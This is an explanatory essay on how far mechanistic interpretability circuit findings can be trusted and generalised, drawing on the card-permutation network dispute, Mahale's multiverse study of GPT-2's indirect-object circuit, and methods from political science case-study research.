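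Stander and colleagues explain the same behaviour with cosets, which are sets of rearrangements such as the 24 that send card 1 to position 5. The first input moves card 1 to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to position 5. Card 1 ends in position 5 only if these two positions are the same. In their example, a neuron assigns the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the value for one input from the value for the other. If the difference is zero, card 1 ends in position 5. Otherwise it ends elsewhere, and when the difference is positive, the neuron favours answers that put it elsewhere. A partner neuron with the signs reversed handles negative differences. There are 25 combinations of card and position, so enough of these neurons can eliminate every answer except the right one.

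The evidence for matrix multiplication looked strong. The diagonal sum and a simpler pattern, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, together explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. The weights that read the inputs consisted almost entirely of entries from the corresponding matrices. Chughtai and colleagues also extracted the product matrix from the hidden layer with hardly any error. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that carried this product, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is above the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing.

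Stander and colleagues replied that most of this fits their account equally well. They describe the network as counting the cosets that a candidate answer shares with the correct one. With the cosets described above, the count is five for the correct answer and three for an answer with two cards swapped. These counts are always one more than the diagonal sums. Only differences between scores affect the network's choice, so the output scores provide no evidence (0 decibels) for either account over the other.

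They also had new evidence from 128 networks they trained on five cards and 100 on six. In more than 99% of neurons, sorting the inputs by coset reduced the variation in the neuron's values, usually to almost nothing. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. They found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, apart from the even-or-odd pattern, where the "matrices" are just 1 and −1. When they altered the networks in several ways, they got the results their account predicted.

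### What the third study did differently

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more five-card networks and found both teams' patterns in all of them. They also found a structure that explains why the patterns occur together. The four-by-four matrices act on four-dimensional space, where each matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced points. For each input, each neuron tracks one of these points and measures its position along a fixed direction. This measurement is a mixture of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues saw. It can also take only five values, because the point has only five possible places, and this is the pattern that Stander and colleagues saw.

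This structure also shows how the neurons produce an answer together, which neither earlier paper had fully explained. Suppose the five points have positions 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 along the fixed direction. The mismatch between a candidate answer and the correct one is itself a rearrangement of the five points, and for these matrices the formula that Wu and colleagues give reduces to:

score = constant − total distance that the mismatch moves points upwards

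The correct answer moves nothing and loses nothing. Any other answer moves at least one point upwards, so it gets a lower score.

The new account also explains a puzzling result from the first paper, in which Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The network needs a neuron for every pair of points. The matrices it learns more often have a set of five points and need at least 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the others has ten points and needs at least 100.

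Wu and colleagues then tested explanations by turning them into proofs. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated how far the right answer's score exceeds the next best. They also calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right on that input. Trying all 14,400 inputs would reveal the network's accuracy without any understanding of how it works, so an explanation has to provide its guarantee with less computation.

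Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average. The proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and many of those departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. The researchers therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks. The proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

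The last result is weaker than it looks, because Wu and colleagues wrote the coset proof themselves and acknowledge that it may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions wherever the coset account left details open. A supporter of that account might write a better proof. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but failure to prove one may be due to a weakness in the proof rather than in the explanation.

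### Which test would have separated the accounts earlier?

Wu and colleagues ran the most useful check by repeating the interventions on networks that cannot use cosets. These networks add numbers on a clock face with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, the hours do not divide into the smaller groups that the coset method needs.

| Intervention | Accuracy on five cards | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
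|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights that read the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Keep the size of negative totals instead of setting them to zero | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues considered the last intervention especially telling. It reduced the loss even further, which they called a "very strange property" that the matrix account did not predict. But the loss also fell on the clock task, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Setting negative numbers to zero is the same as taking half of x plus half of its absolute value:

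max(0, x) = (x + |x|) / 2

Wu and colleagues show that, in their account, the x parts cancel across neurons, so only the absolute values matter and the intervention just doubles the signal. The result is therefore at best straw-in-the-wind evidence for cosets, although it had looked like a smoking gun.

This check was possible before publication because Chughtai and colleagues had already trained networks on addition modulo 113, and 113 is also prime. Anyone who listed the rival explanations for the interventions could have tested them on those networks.

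A similarly quick check would have exposed the gap in the matrix account. Under that account, a neuron can use any mixture of matrix entries, so there is no reason to expect only a few distinct values. A histogram of a single neuron's values would have shown them, and Stander and colleagues noticed the cosets this way.

The output scores could also have shown that both accounts were incomplete. The diagonal sum and the coset count treat all answers with two cards exchanged alike, but the formula above gives a penalty of 2 for exchanging the points at 4 and 2, and a penalty of 8 for exchanging those at 4 and −4. An analyst could have compared the scores of these wrong answers without looking inside the network. None of these checks would have supplied the third explanation, but they would have shown that the first two were not, in Zaks's terms, mutually exclusive.

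### One task analysed 15,840 ways

The card networks show that two competent teams can disagree, but not how often they do. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already shown that the choice of ablation method can move a circuit's faithfulness score from below 0% to above 100%. Mahale used their software library and varied seven choices at once: how to search for important connections, how to disable the others, which altered prompts to use, how to score a circuit, how strict a threshold to apply, how to word the prompts, and which prompts to sample. Every option came from a published implementation.

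Mahale preregistered the study, recording the plan and the decision rules before running the analysis, and drafted one abstract for each possible result. The plan had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how widely the contributions are spread. The table shows how often each of the nine possible statements occurred.

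| Layers that dominate | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

If two analysts each picked one of these 7,561 combinations at random, their statements would differ 73.2% of the time. The two most common statements attribute the same behaviour to opposite ends of the network. Agreeing on one choice in advance would help only a little. Fixing the scoring method, the most influential choice, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.

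The circuits also had little in common. Mahale measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, and the median was 4%. But a low overlap does not always mean that two circuits contradict each other, because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap with it of only 0.1%. Given the sizes Mahale reports, nearly half of all pairs could not have exceeded 4% even if the smaller circuit were always entirely inside the larger one.

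Circuit size affects the statements too. When Mahale dropped size from the statement, leaving only the layers, the rate of disagreement fell from 73.2% to 57.3%. Comparing only circuits of the same size reduced it to 27.1%. This is probably the fairest figure, since it measures how often analysts who agree on how large a circuit to look for still disagree about where it is, but it averages over very different groups. The circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all received the same statement, presumably because a circuit that large reaches most of the network. Among smaller circuits of equal size, between 34% and 58% of pairs received different statements.

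In the pooled data, random circuits disagreed less often than discovered ones, but this was another effect of size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size by layer alone, random ones disagreed 38.2% of the time and discovered ones 27.1%. The search methods therefore do better than random selection, though by less than one would hope.

Mahale tested one defence of the methods, that structurally different circuits may do the same thing and the disagreement is therefore only about wording. The test compared which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits matched on 60% of prompts, roughly what chance would produce given their accuracy, and Cohen's kappa was 0.015.

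A better defence is that many of these circuits would never have reached publication. A third of them had only ten connections, and circuits of that size got only about half the prompts right, so a careful analyst would reject them. The study measures disagreement among defensible settings, but some of those settings produce circuits too poor to defend. It would be useful to know the rate of disagreement among circuits that also pass a demanding test of faithfulness.

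There are other reasons not to treat 73.2% as a rate for the field. It comes from one model and one task. It also depends on a program Mahale wrote to turn circuits into statements, although redrawing the program's size categories in nine ways kept the rate between 70% and 77%. The threshold rule discarded 52.3% of the runs, but one of the four scoring methods lost only 13 of its 3,960 runs while another lost 3,083. As a result, over half of the surviving circuits come from a single scoring method. Mahale has preregistered a smaller replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

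### Could a company file a circuit with a regulator?

Mahale turned circuits into statements because of the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. A company might well want to submit a circuit as evidence of how its system works, though none of the provisions Mahale quotes mentions circuits.

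Mahale proposes that the company list the analytic choices a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, then run them all and report the share that supports its statement. A regulator would accept the statement only if that share reached a set level, such as 80%, 90% or 95%. The share was 41.1% for the most common statement about GPT-2 small. Even in the vaguest version, which offered only two possible statements, it was 72.9%.

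The proposal spares the regulator from having to decide which settings are correct. However, 95% agreement would not show that a statement is true. The complicated alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues tested gave consistently perfect scores on untrained networks, so every analyst who used them would have agreed on a false conclusion. A company could also raise its share by listing fewer alternatives or writing a vaguer statement. The measure is therefore more useful for identifying fragile claims than for approving solid ones.

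### The same method on different prompts

Analysts who agree on every setting may still obtain different circuits because they use different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard examined this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), using three standard tasks with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. For GPT-2 small, they first calculated the exact effect of each connection separately for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so a connection that matters a great deal on one prompt may matter little on another. Most automated searches estimate these effects with a faster approximation, and the standard deviation of those estimates often exceeded their mean.

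To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56, which means two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The overlap was 0.79 with freshly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. It may have been lower with redrawn prompts partly because drawing with repeats leaves out over a third of the originals, so each search has less information. Circuits in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 small.

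Changing the settings could alter the circuit more. In one Llama model, on the task of choosing a later year, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.09. But these circuits had only 10 to 33 connections, so changing a few of them greatly affects the overlap. On the indirect-object task, the same model's circuits had 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. As in Mahale's study, some of the instability comes from circuits that a basic faithfulness test would have eliminated.

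Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should count as stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across 100 or more resampled datasets. Analysts could easily report this figure, but it would not reveal disagreements like the one over the card networks, where the two teams saw regular patterns in hundreds of networks and differed about what those patterns meant.

### Independent coders

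Social scientists have long faced the objection that their conclusions depend on who read the documents. They often respond by having two people classify the same material separately and reporting how often the two agree. Scholars who study meaning in its historical context often object that someone who has spent years with a community will notice things in an interview that a second reader with a rulebook will miss, so high agreement may only show that the categories are shallow.

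The remedy is easy to apply to labels for features and heads. Two analysts can label the same features independently and, unlike most coders, can then settle a disagreement by experiment. But they can agree on individual labels and still disagree about the mechanism. Two coders might have agreed that the card networks contained matrix entries and that their neurons took few distinct values, and still have drawn opposite conclusions.

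López and colleagues' charitable and sceptical AI agents are a more adversarial version of the same remedy. Each had to support every decision with a quotation and a page number. Both ran on Claude Code, so they may have shared some misreadings despite their different instructions.

A circuit analyst should adopt the sceptic, but should not count only the evidence both agents agree on. The sceptic in a circuit study can run new experiments as well as reinterpret existing ones, so a disagreement is often a reason to run another test. For example, a rule that kept only uncontested evidence might have discarded the strange effect of keeping negative totals in the card networks, whereas a sceptic could have tried the same intervention on the clock.

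### Preregistration

Fairfield and Charman's doubts about predicting archival evidence in advance apply less to circuit work, where Mahale could fix the settings, measures and pass marks before running the analysis. But preregistration was not enough on its own, because the planned comparison with random circuits pointed in the wrong direction and only the breakdown by size revealed why. Mahale reports both results, which is probably the best way to handle such a conflict.

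Preregistration is also harder to verify for a public model than for a clinical trial, where patients' outcomes do not exist when the researchers register their plan. Anyone can run an ablation on GPT-2 in seconds, so a timestamp on the plan does not show whether the analyst had already tried the experiment. Mahale disclosed a small trial run that preceded the plan. A stronger safeguard would be for a second analyst to choose the test prompts after the first has committed to a prediction.

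### Linked sources and the DA-RT rules

Some political scientists want authors to link each important citation to an excerpt from the source and a note on how it supports the claim. Readers can then check whether the excerpt does support the claim. Critics point to the labour involved, copyright, and the risk that a short excerpt will mislead people who do not know the rest of the archive.

The American Political Science Association's initiative on Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT) asked authors to share their data, explain how they collected it, and show how the evidence led to their conclusions. When journal editors agreed to enforce such requirements from 2016, more than a thousand political scientists petitioned for a delay. Many worried about people who had spoken to them in confidence, sometimes under dangerous governments. Others thought the rules imposed the habits of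 statistical research on scholars with different aims.

Another objection was that explaining every inference takes too much work. In the research on Chile's tax reform, the original account of the case took 583 words. An appendix that applied process tracing's tests to the evidence took 1,324, and a version with explicit Bayesian probabilities took about 10,000. The book from the same research covers 33 other reforms, and explaining every inference at that length would make such a book almost impossible to write.

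Most of these objections do not apply to circuits. Studying attention heads raises no confidentiality concerns, and anyone can download GPT-2 and run the same prompts. Researchers can link a claim to the code that produced the number. Mahale, for instance, provides a script that checks every figure in the manuscript against the stored results. Lan and colleagues propose a system that would also record which experiments, assumptions and other claims each conclusion depends on. The main exception is research on commercial models. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku without access to its weights, however carefully Anthropic describes the experiments.

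Sharing everything does not settle what the evidence means. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues both published their code, but it still took a third team to resolve the dispute over the card networks. It would have helped most to explain how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion over its rivals, the requirement that political scientists found most burdensome. This is also more manageable for a circuit paper, which usually rests on a few central experiments. For the intervention that kept negative totals, it would have meant writing a sentence or two about why a network without cosets should respond differently, which could then have been checked on the 113-hour clock.

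## What can one circuit in one model show about others?

Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit using 15 sentence templates, one task, one model, and the final checkpoint of one training run. Researchers might want to extend the result to other templates, tasks, models, checkpoints, or training runs, but success with one of these is little evidence that the result will extend to the others.

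| Where the claim might extend | What changes | Example for the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | The wording, with the same task | Sentences that mention three people |
| Other tasks | The task, in the same model | Completing a year |
| Other training runs and checkpoints | The random starting weights, or the amount of training | A second GPT-2 small, trained from scratch |
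| Other models | The size, architecture or training data | Pythia or Llama |

Most circuit papers sample each of these populations only once. Many early researchers hoped that this would be enough. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim known as universality. They had found curve detectors in several image-recognition networks, but they described the claim as speculative. They wrote that researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" if the strongest form of the claim were true, but would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year" if it were mostly false.

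*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats universality as a sampling problem. A sample should represent its population, but nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. Existing models are a poor substitute because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes.

### How political scientists generalize from one case

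Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba raised the best-known doubts about single cases in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994). They argued that one observation can rarely test a theory, because most outcomes have several causes, measurements contain errors, and chance affects events. They mainly advised researchers to collect more observations, from within the same case if necessary.

Circuit analysts can separate several causes by changing one at a time, and can reduce measurement error by using more prompts, but chance is harder to account for. A finished network computes essentially the same logits for the same prompt every time, but its training started from random weights, and different starting weights might have produced a different circuit. Running 100,000 prompts through one network gives no information about whether they would have.

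Collier and Henry Brady replied to the three authors in *Rethinking Social Inquiry* (2004), arguing that evidence about the steps of a process is valuable in a different way from an extra row in a dataset. Ronald Rogowski pointed out that single cases had overturned theories. Arend Lijphart's study of the Netherlands is an example. Many political scientists expected democracy to be unstable wherever religion and class split citizens into separate camps. The Dutch were split this way but had a stable democracy, which Lijphart attributed to cooperation between the camps' leaders. A study of one country could not show how often such cooperation keeps a democracy stable, but it showed that the theory left something out.

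How much a case can show also depends on why the researcher chose it. In a 2008 guide to case selection, Jason Seawright and John Gerring distinguish typical cases, which fit a known pattern and can reveal the mechanism behind it, from deviant cases like the Netherlands, which break the pattern and can reveal a missing condition. Harry Eckstein had described two other kinds in 1975. In a most-likely case, a theory should hold if it holds anywhere, so failure is very damaging and success proves little. Process tracing calls this a hoop test. In a least-likely case, the theory is not expected to hold, so failure proves little, but success is strong support and can serve as a smoking gun. Robert Michels, who believed that a small elite ends up controlling every organisation, studied socialist parties because they were committed to democracy. If even these parties became oligarchies, other organisations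 probably would too.

Researchers also limit their claims with scope conditions. Skocpol, for instance, did not extend her explanation of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions to countries with a colonial past. A good scope condition comes with a reason why the mechanism would work differently outside it. An obvious scope condition for the indirect-object procedure is that only one of the names may appear twice, since the procedure fails when both do.

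### Other prompts and other tasks

Even sentences that meet this condition may not share a circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt and groups similar circuits together. In GPT-2 small, the groups depend mainly on whether the indirect object or the subject comes first. In Pythia-160M, they depend on narrower details of the template, and in Gemma-2 2B, neither distinction separates the groups cleanly. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the differences in wording that matter in GPT-2 small matter in the same way in the other two models.

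*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also finds a rough split by name order in GPT-2. When the researchers mixed prompts of different complexity, all 99 prompts with three people formed their own group. The researchers had set the number of groups to match the number of prompt types, so some split was inevitable, and the evidence is how closely the groups matched the types.

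Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a copying task in which the model sees a series of unrelated words, then the beginning of the series again, and has to supply the next word. The researchers searched for circuits separately with rare, intermediate and common words. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But when the researchers tested each circuit on the other kinds of word, connections found for only one kind also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections common to most kinds recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search had apparently been choosing among interchangeable connections.

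This test could have missed an advantage of one to three percentage points in accuracy, but it can detect real differences. When the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure. Testing the circuits for the two name orders on each other's prompts would show whether GPT-2 has two mechanisms or one that looks different in each search.

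Across tasks, a different problem is that a circuit may generalize too well. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLPs that seemed most important as that prompt's circuit. Components selected for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 89% of each prompt's circuit. This overlap seems to be strong evidence that one circuit serves the whole task.

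Removing the circuits for other tasks did almost as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. The difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. Most of the components were MLPs that the models seem to use for everything. Changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. With the first method, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

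Removing a circuit made of individual neurons, by contrast, mainly hurt its own task, but the neurons that appeared for at least half the prompts made up only about 4% of each prompt's circuit. Recurrence across prompts is thus an easy hoop test for large components, because a component that every task needs will also pass. An analyst who claims that a circuit is specific to a task should also report how removing it affects other tasks.

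### Other training runs and checkpoints

Before saying that two networks have the same circuit, an analyst has to decide what "same" means. Trott lists five possibilities. The components might do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. Doing the same job is the minimum, and the case for sameness is stronger if the circuits also match in other ways.

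Trott tested two of these possibilities on heads that attend to the previous token. The study covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size using different random seeds. In nearly every run, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their depth was less consistent. In the smallest models, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

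The development curves of runs of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, compared with 0.95 for runs of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and end high will be strongly correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look. The similar starting point is better evidence. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

These heads are simple and useful, and the runs shared an architecture and training data, so this was close to a most-likely case for universality. Trott similarly calls it a "lower bound" on how hard the problem is. Even so, the heads appeared in different layers when only the random seed changed, so we should not expect more complicated heads found in one model to be in the same place in another.

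Heads can also change function during a single training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks: the indirect-object task, completing a year, matching a verb to its subject, and choosing a pronoun that fits a name. In Pythia-160m, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. Late in training, the head that did most to continue sequences such as "11, 12" lost this function while another gained it. The model still performed the tasks about as well as before.

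Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the indirect-object algorithm had changed along with the heads. They measured each step with a ratio:

share of the step explained = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating every component that could affect the step

The share was above 70% for the last step, in which heads raise or lower the scores of names, and generally above 50% for the earlier steps. None of the shares changed dramatically after the circuit formed, in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm was therefore more stable than the heads that carried it out.

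This is good evidence that heads with the expected roles remain important. It is weaker evidence that the models use nothing else, since another mechanism could also contribute when the share is 50%. Tigges and colleagues applied the measure to only one task, and they expect harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. All the models came from one family with the same training data, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among unrelated models would.

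Since an algorithm can stay the same while the heads that implement it change, universality may be worth looking for at a more abstract level than individual heads. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers from different random starting weights to predict a sequence that moves randomly between four states. Their weights were almost unrelated, but each network had a three-dimensional subspace of activations that was necessary and sufficient for the task. These subspaces were nearly perpendicular across networks, yet the activations in them correlated at about 0.99 after a linear adjustment. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models up to the size of Pythia-70m, finding that features match across training runs once the analyst rotates one network's activations to line up with the other's.

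Some of this agreement was probably unavoidable. The best prediction in Schiffman's task depends only on the current state, so any network that does well has to represent that state somehow. Finding that representation in all three networks confirms that they solved the task, but it is weaker evidence of how they solved it.

### Steel's comparative process tracing

Applying a result from one population to another raises a problem that philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To know that a result from rats applies to people, we seem to need to know how the mechanism works in people, but if we knew that, we would not need the rat study. Daniel Steel proposed a way out in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which he called comparative process tracing.

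Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates the problem of extrapolation with Steel's example of aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in various animals, but its effect differs between species because their metabolisms differ. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many people in the same populations had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Researchers therefore needed to know whether the mechanism found in animals also operated in people.

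In Steel's method, the researcher first traces the whole mechanism in animals, then compares animals with people only at the stages where they are likely to differ. The best stage to compare is a late bottleneck, one close to the outcome that every effect has to pass through. Suppose there are five stages between exposure and cancer, and the species are likely to differ only at the third and fifth. If the fifth is a bottleneck, and exposure changes it in people as it does in animals, then nothing at the third stage can have blocked the effect, so the researcher doesn't need to compare the species there.

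Steel wrote about biology and social science, so applying the method to a circuit is new. In the indirect-object task, the cause is which name appears twice, and the outcome is the model's preference for the other name. The most likely bottleneck is the attention of the heads that copy a name to the last position. In a new model, an analyst could change "John gave a drink to" to "Mary gave a drink to" and see whether these heads shift their attention from Mary to John. If they do, an earlier part of the network must have detected the repetition and passed the information on, and the analyst does not need to find that part first.

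The analyst also has to check whether the identified heads form a bottleneck. A name can reach the last position only through attention, so all the heads that write there form a bottleneck together. The few that the analyst has identified may not, mainly because backup heads may also carry the name. One test is to give the identified heads the attention weights they had on the changed sentence, without intervening on the rest of the model. If this reverses most of the preference, little of the effect bypasses them.

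The results for Pythia show where the mechanism does in fact differ between models.

| Stage in GPT-2 small | Why another model might differ | What Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token and induction heads detect the repeated name | Both kinds supply the same signal, so a model could manage with one | No duplicate token heads in the 160-million-parameter model's circuit, but some in the larger models' |
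| S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from the subject | The signal could be the name, its position or both | Present in every model, with both signals in the smallest |
| Name movers copy the remaining name | Several heads can share the work, so their number and position may vary | Present in every model |
| Negative name movers, which Pythia researchers call copy suppression heads, lower a name's score | The effect depends on which name they lower | They help, by lowering the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the right one |

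The bottleneck test would probably succeed in Pythia-160m, even though one kind of head from the first stage is missing. This illustrates an objection that Russo (2009) raises in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book. Steel's method can show that a cause has an effect in the new population, but not that the mechanism is the same, because several mechanisms could produce that effect. This is a serious limitation for circuit analysts, who are usually studying the mechanism itself. To claim that duplicate token heads exist in a new model, an analyst has to look for them.

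The last row presents another difficulty, because Steel's inference requires that the different routes from cause to effect do not work against each other. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers oppose the name movers. An analyst who found both kinds of head in a new model would therefore have to measure their combined effect to know whether it is positive.

Each automated search with *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for circuit analysis, took between 86 and 366 seconds in six families of model. So when the weights are available, searching the second model is often easier than inferring its circuit from the first. The search identifies components and connections but not what they do. Steel's method can still make that easier to work out, because researchers can use it to choose which roles to check.

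It helps less with models that nobody can examine yet. Khosrowi distinguishes explaining an effect that has already occurred in the new population, as with aflatoxin, from predicting the effect of something nobody has tried there. For example, people in some places have used mosquito nets meant to prevent malaria for fishing, and statistics from a region that has never received nets cannot show whether that would happen there. Khosrowi suggests asking the residents. A company that hopes a circuit will persist in next year's model is in a similar position, except that it has no equivalent group to consult.

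### Do circuits carry over between model families?

The indirect-object results for Pythia come from a single model family. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared three families on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six models answered at least 98% correctly. The researchers swapped the two numbers to make a corrupted prompt, then patched each head to see how much of the original answer it restored. In the four Qwen models, they also patched connections between heads.

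| Model | Share restored by the strongest head | By the second strongest | By the strongest listed connection between heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3b | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.23 | 0.09 | Not tested |
| Gemma2-9b-instruct | 0.08 | 0.07 | Not tested |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two heads create a "greater than" signal, while Llama and Gemma spread this work over many heads. The first two columns support this contrast for Gemma but not for Llama, whose strongest head stands out more than the largest Qwen model's does. The Qwen models also differ widely in how their heads connect, since two of the four have a strong link between heads and the other two have only weak links.

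Their other evidence is about where the signal first appears. They plotted each layer's activations along the two directions in which they vary most. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answer "Yes" separated from those with the answer "No" only after the layer containing the key heads. In Llama and Gemma they separated earlier, so the strongest heads there seem to pass on a signal that already exists. This difference is real but may be smaller than it looks, because a weak signal would not show up in those two directions and so might also be present earlier in the Qwen models. Training a probe on the earlier layers would be an easy way to check.

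The study also can't show that model family caused the difference. Llama and Gemma were the two largest models and the only ones labelled as instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. King, Keohane and Verba would call this design indeterminate, because it has too few cases to separate the possible causes. Size is an unlikely explanation for Llama, which is only slightly larger than the biggest Qwen model. Instruction tuning is harder to dismiss, but repeating the experiment on the versions of Llama and Gemma without it would show whether it explains the difference.

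More abstract descriptions seem to apply to more models. Schiffman also examined GPT-2 in three sizes and one model each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In all six, a single direction in the activations controlled whether a verb was singular or plural, and reversing it changed grammatical number throughout the text the models wrote. For the indirect-object task, all six passed information through two small parts of the activations, and a linear operation connecting these parts transferred between families. These results don't contradict the study of number comparison, since models can represent the same variable while computing it with different heads. However, a claim about the variable explains less about any one model than a claim about its heads.

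Other studies propose scope conditions based on the kind of model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* repeats its analysis of Qwen-3 on two sizes of Gemma-3. In the 1-billion-parameter model, features for managing stored information had a clear causal effect (0.27), while those for writing and reading it had almost none (0.06 and 0.05). In the 4-billion-parameter model, the effects for writing and reading rose to 0.29 and 0.33. Qwen-3 had shown the same order, with the effect for managing information appearing at a smaller size, so the claim about writing and reading probably needs a minimum model size as a scope condition. The agreement is more convincing because the researchers rebuilt the features from scratch for each Gemma model.

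*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that circuit details differ between architectures among models with about 1 billion parameters. It suggests regularities may instead exist within a class of models. For example, all small mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their MLPs for each token, might have certain circuits built on heads that attend to the previous token. This is still a hypothesis, but the right kind of claim for case-study research, because it specifies a population and the next case to examine.

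### What kind of case is GPT-2 small?

Researchers rarely choose GPT-2 small because of how it relates to a wider population of models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives unusually clear reasons for studying the indirect-object task in that model, and they are sensible but all about convenience: the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, each answer is a single token, the templates are easy to vary, and other researchers have already described the circuit.

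GPT-2 small is not typical of current language models. It has 124 million parameters, while the smallest of the number-comparison models has 1.7 billion, and it uses an older method of representing token positions. Its circuit for choosing between names might still be typical, but researchers could only know that by studying the same circuit in many other models, which would remove the need for a typical case.

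What one circuit shows about others depends on what kind of case it is for a particular claim. Consider the claim that people can break a model's behaviour down into a small set of parts with clear jobs. A small model doing a simple task on sentences from a few templates is a most-likely case, one where the claim should hold if it holds anywhere, so success there gives little reason to expect success in a model a thousand times larger. Failure is more informative, and the indirect-object circuit failed both Wang and colleagues' own search for missing components and all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. If a complete account is this hard to obtain under such favourable conditions, claims to have one for a much larger model need very strong evidence.

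For other claims, GPT-2 small is a least-likely case. Planning ahead is probably easier for large models, so finding it in GPT-2 small would be a good reason to expect it in larger ones, while not finding it would be little evidence that they lack it. But if dropout encourages backup heads, which compensate when other heads are ablated, GPT-2 was a favourable place to look for compensation. McGrath and colleagues' larger model was a harder test because it was trained without dropout, so finding compensation there was stronger evidence that it is general.

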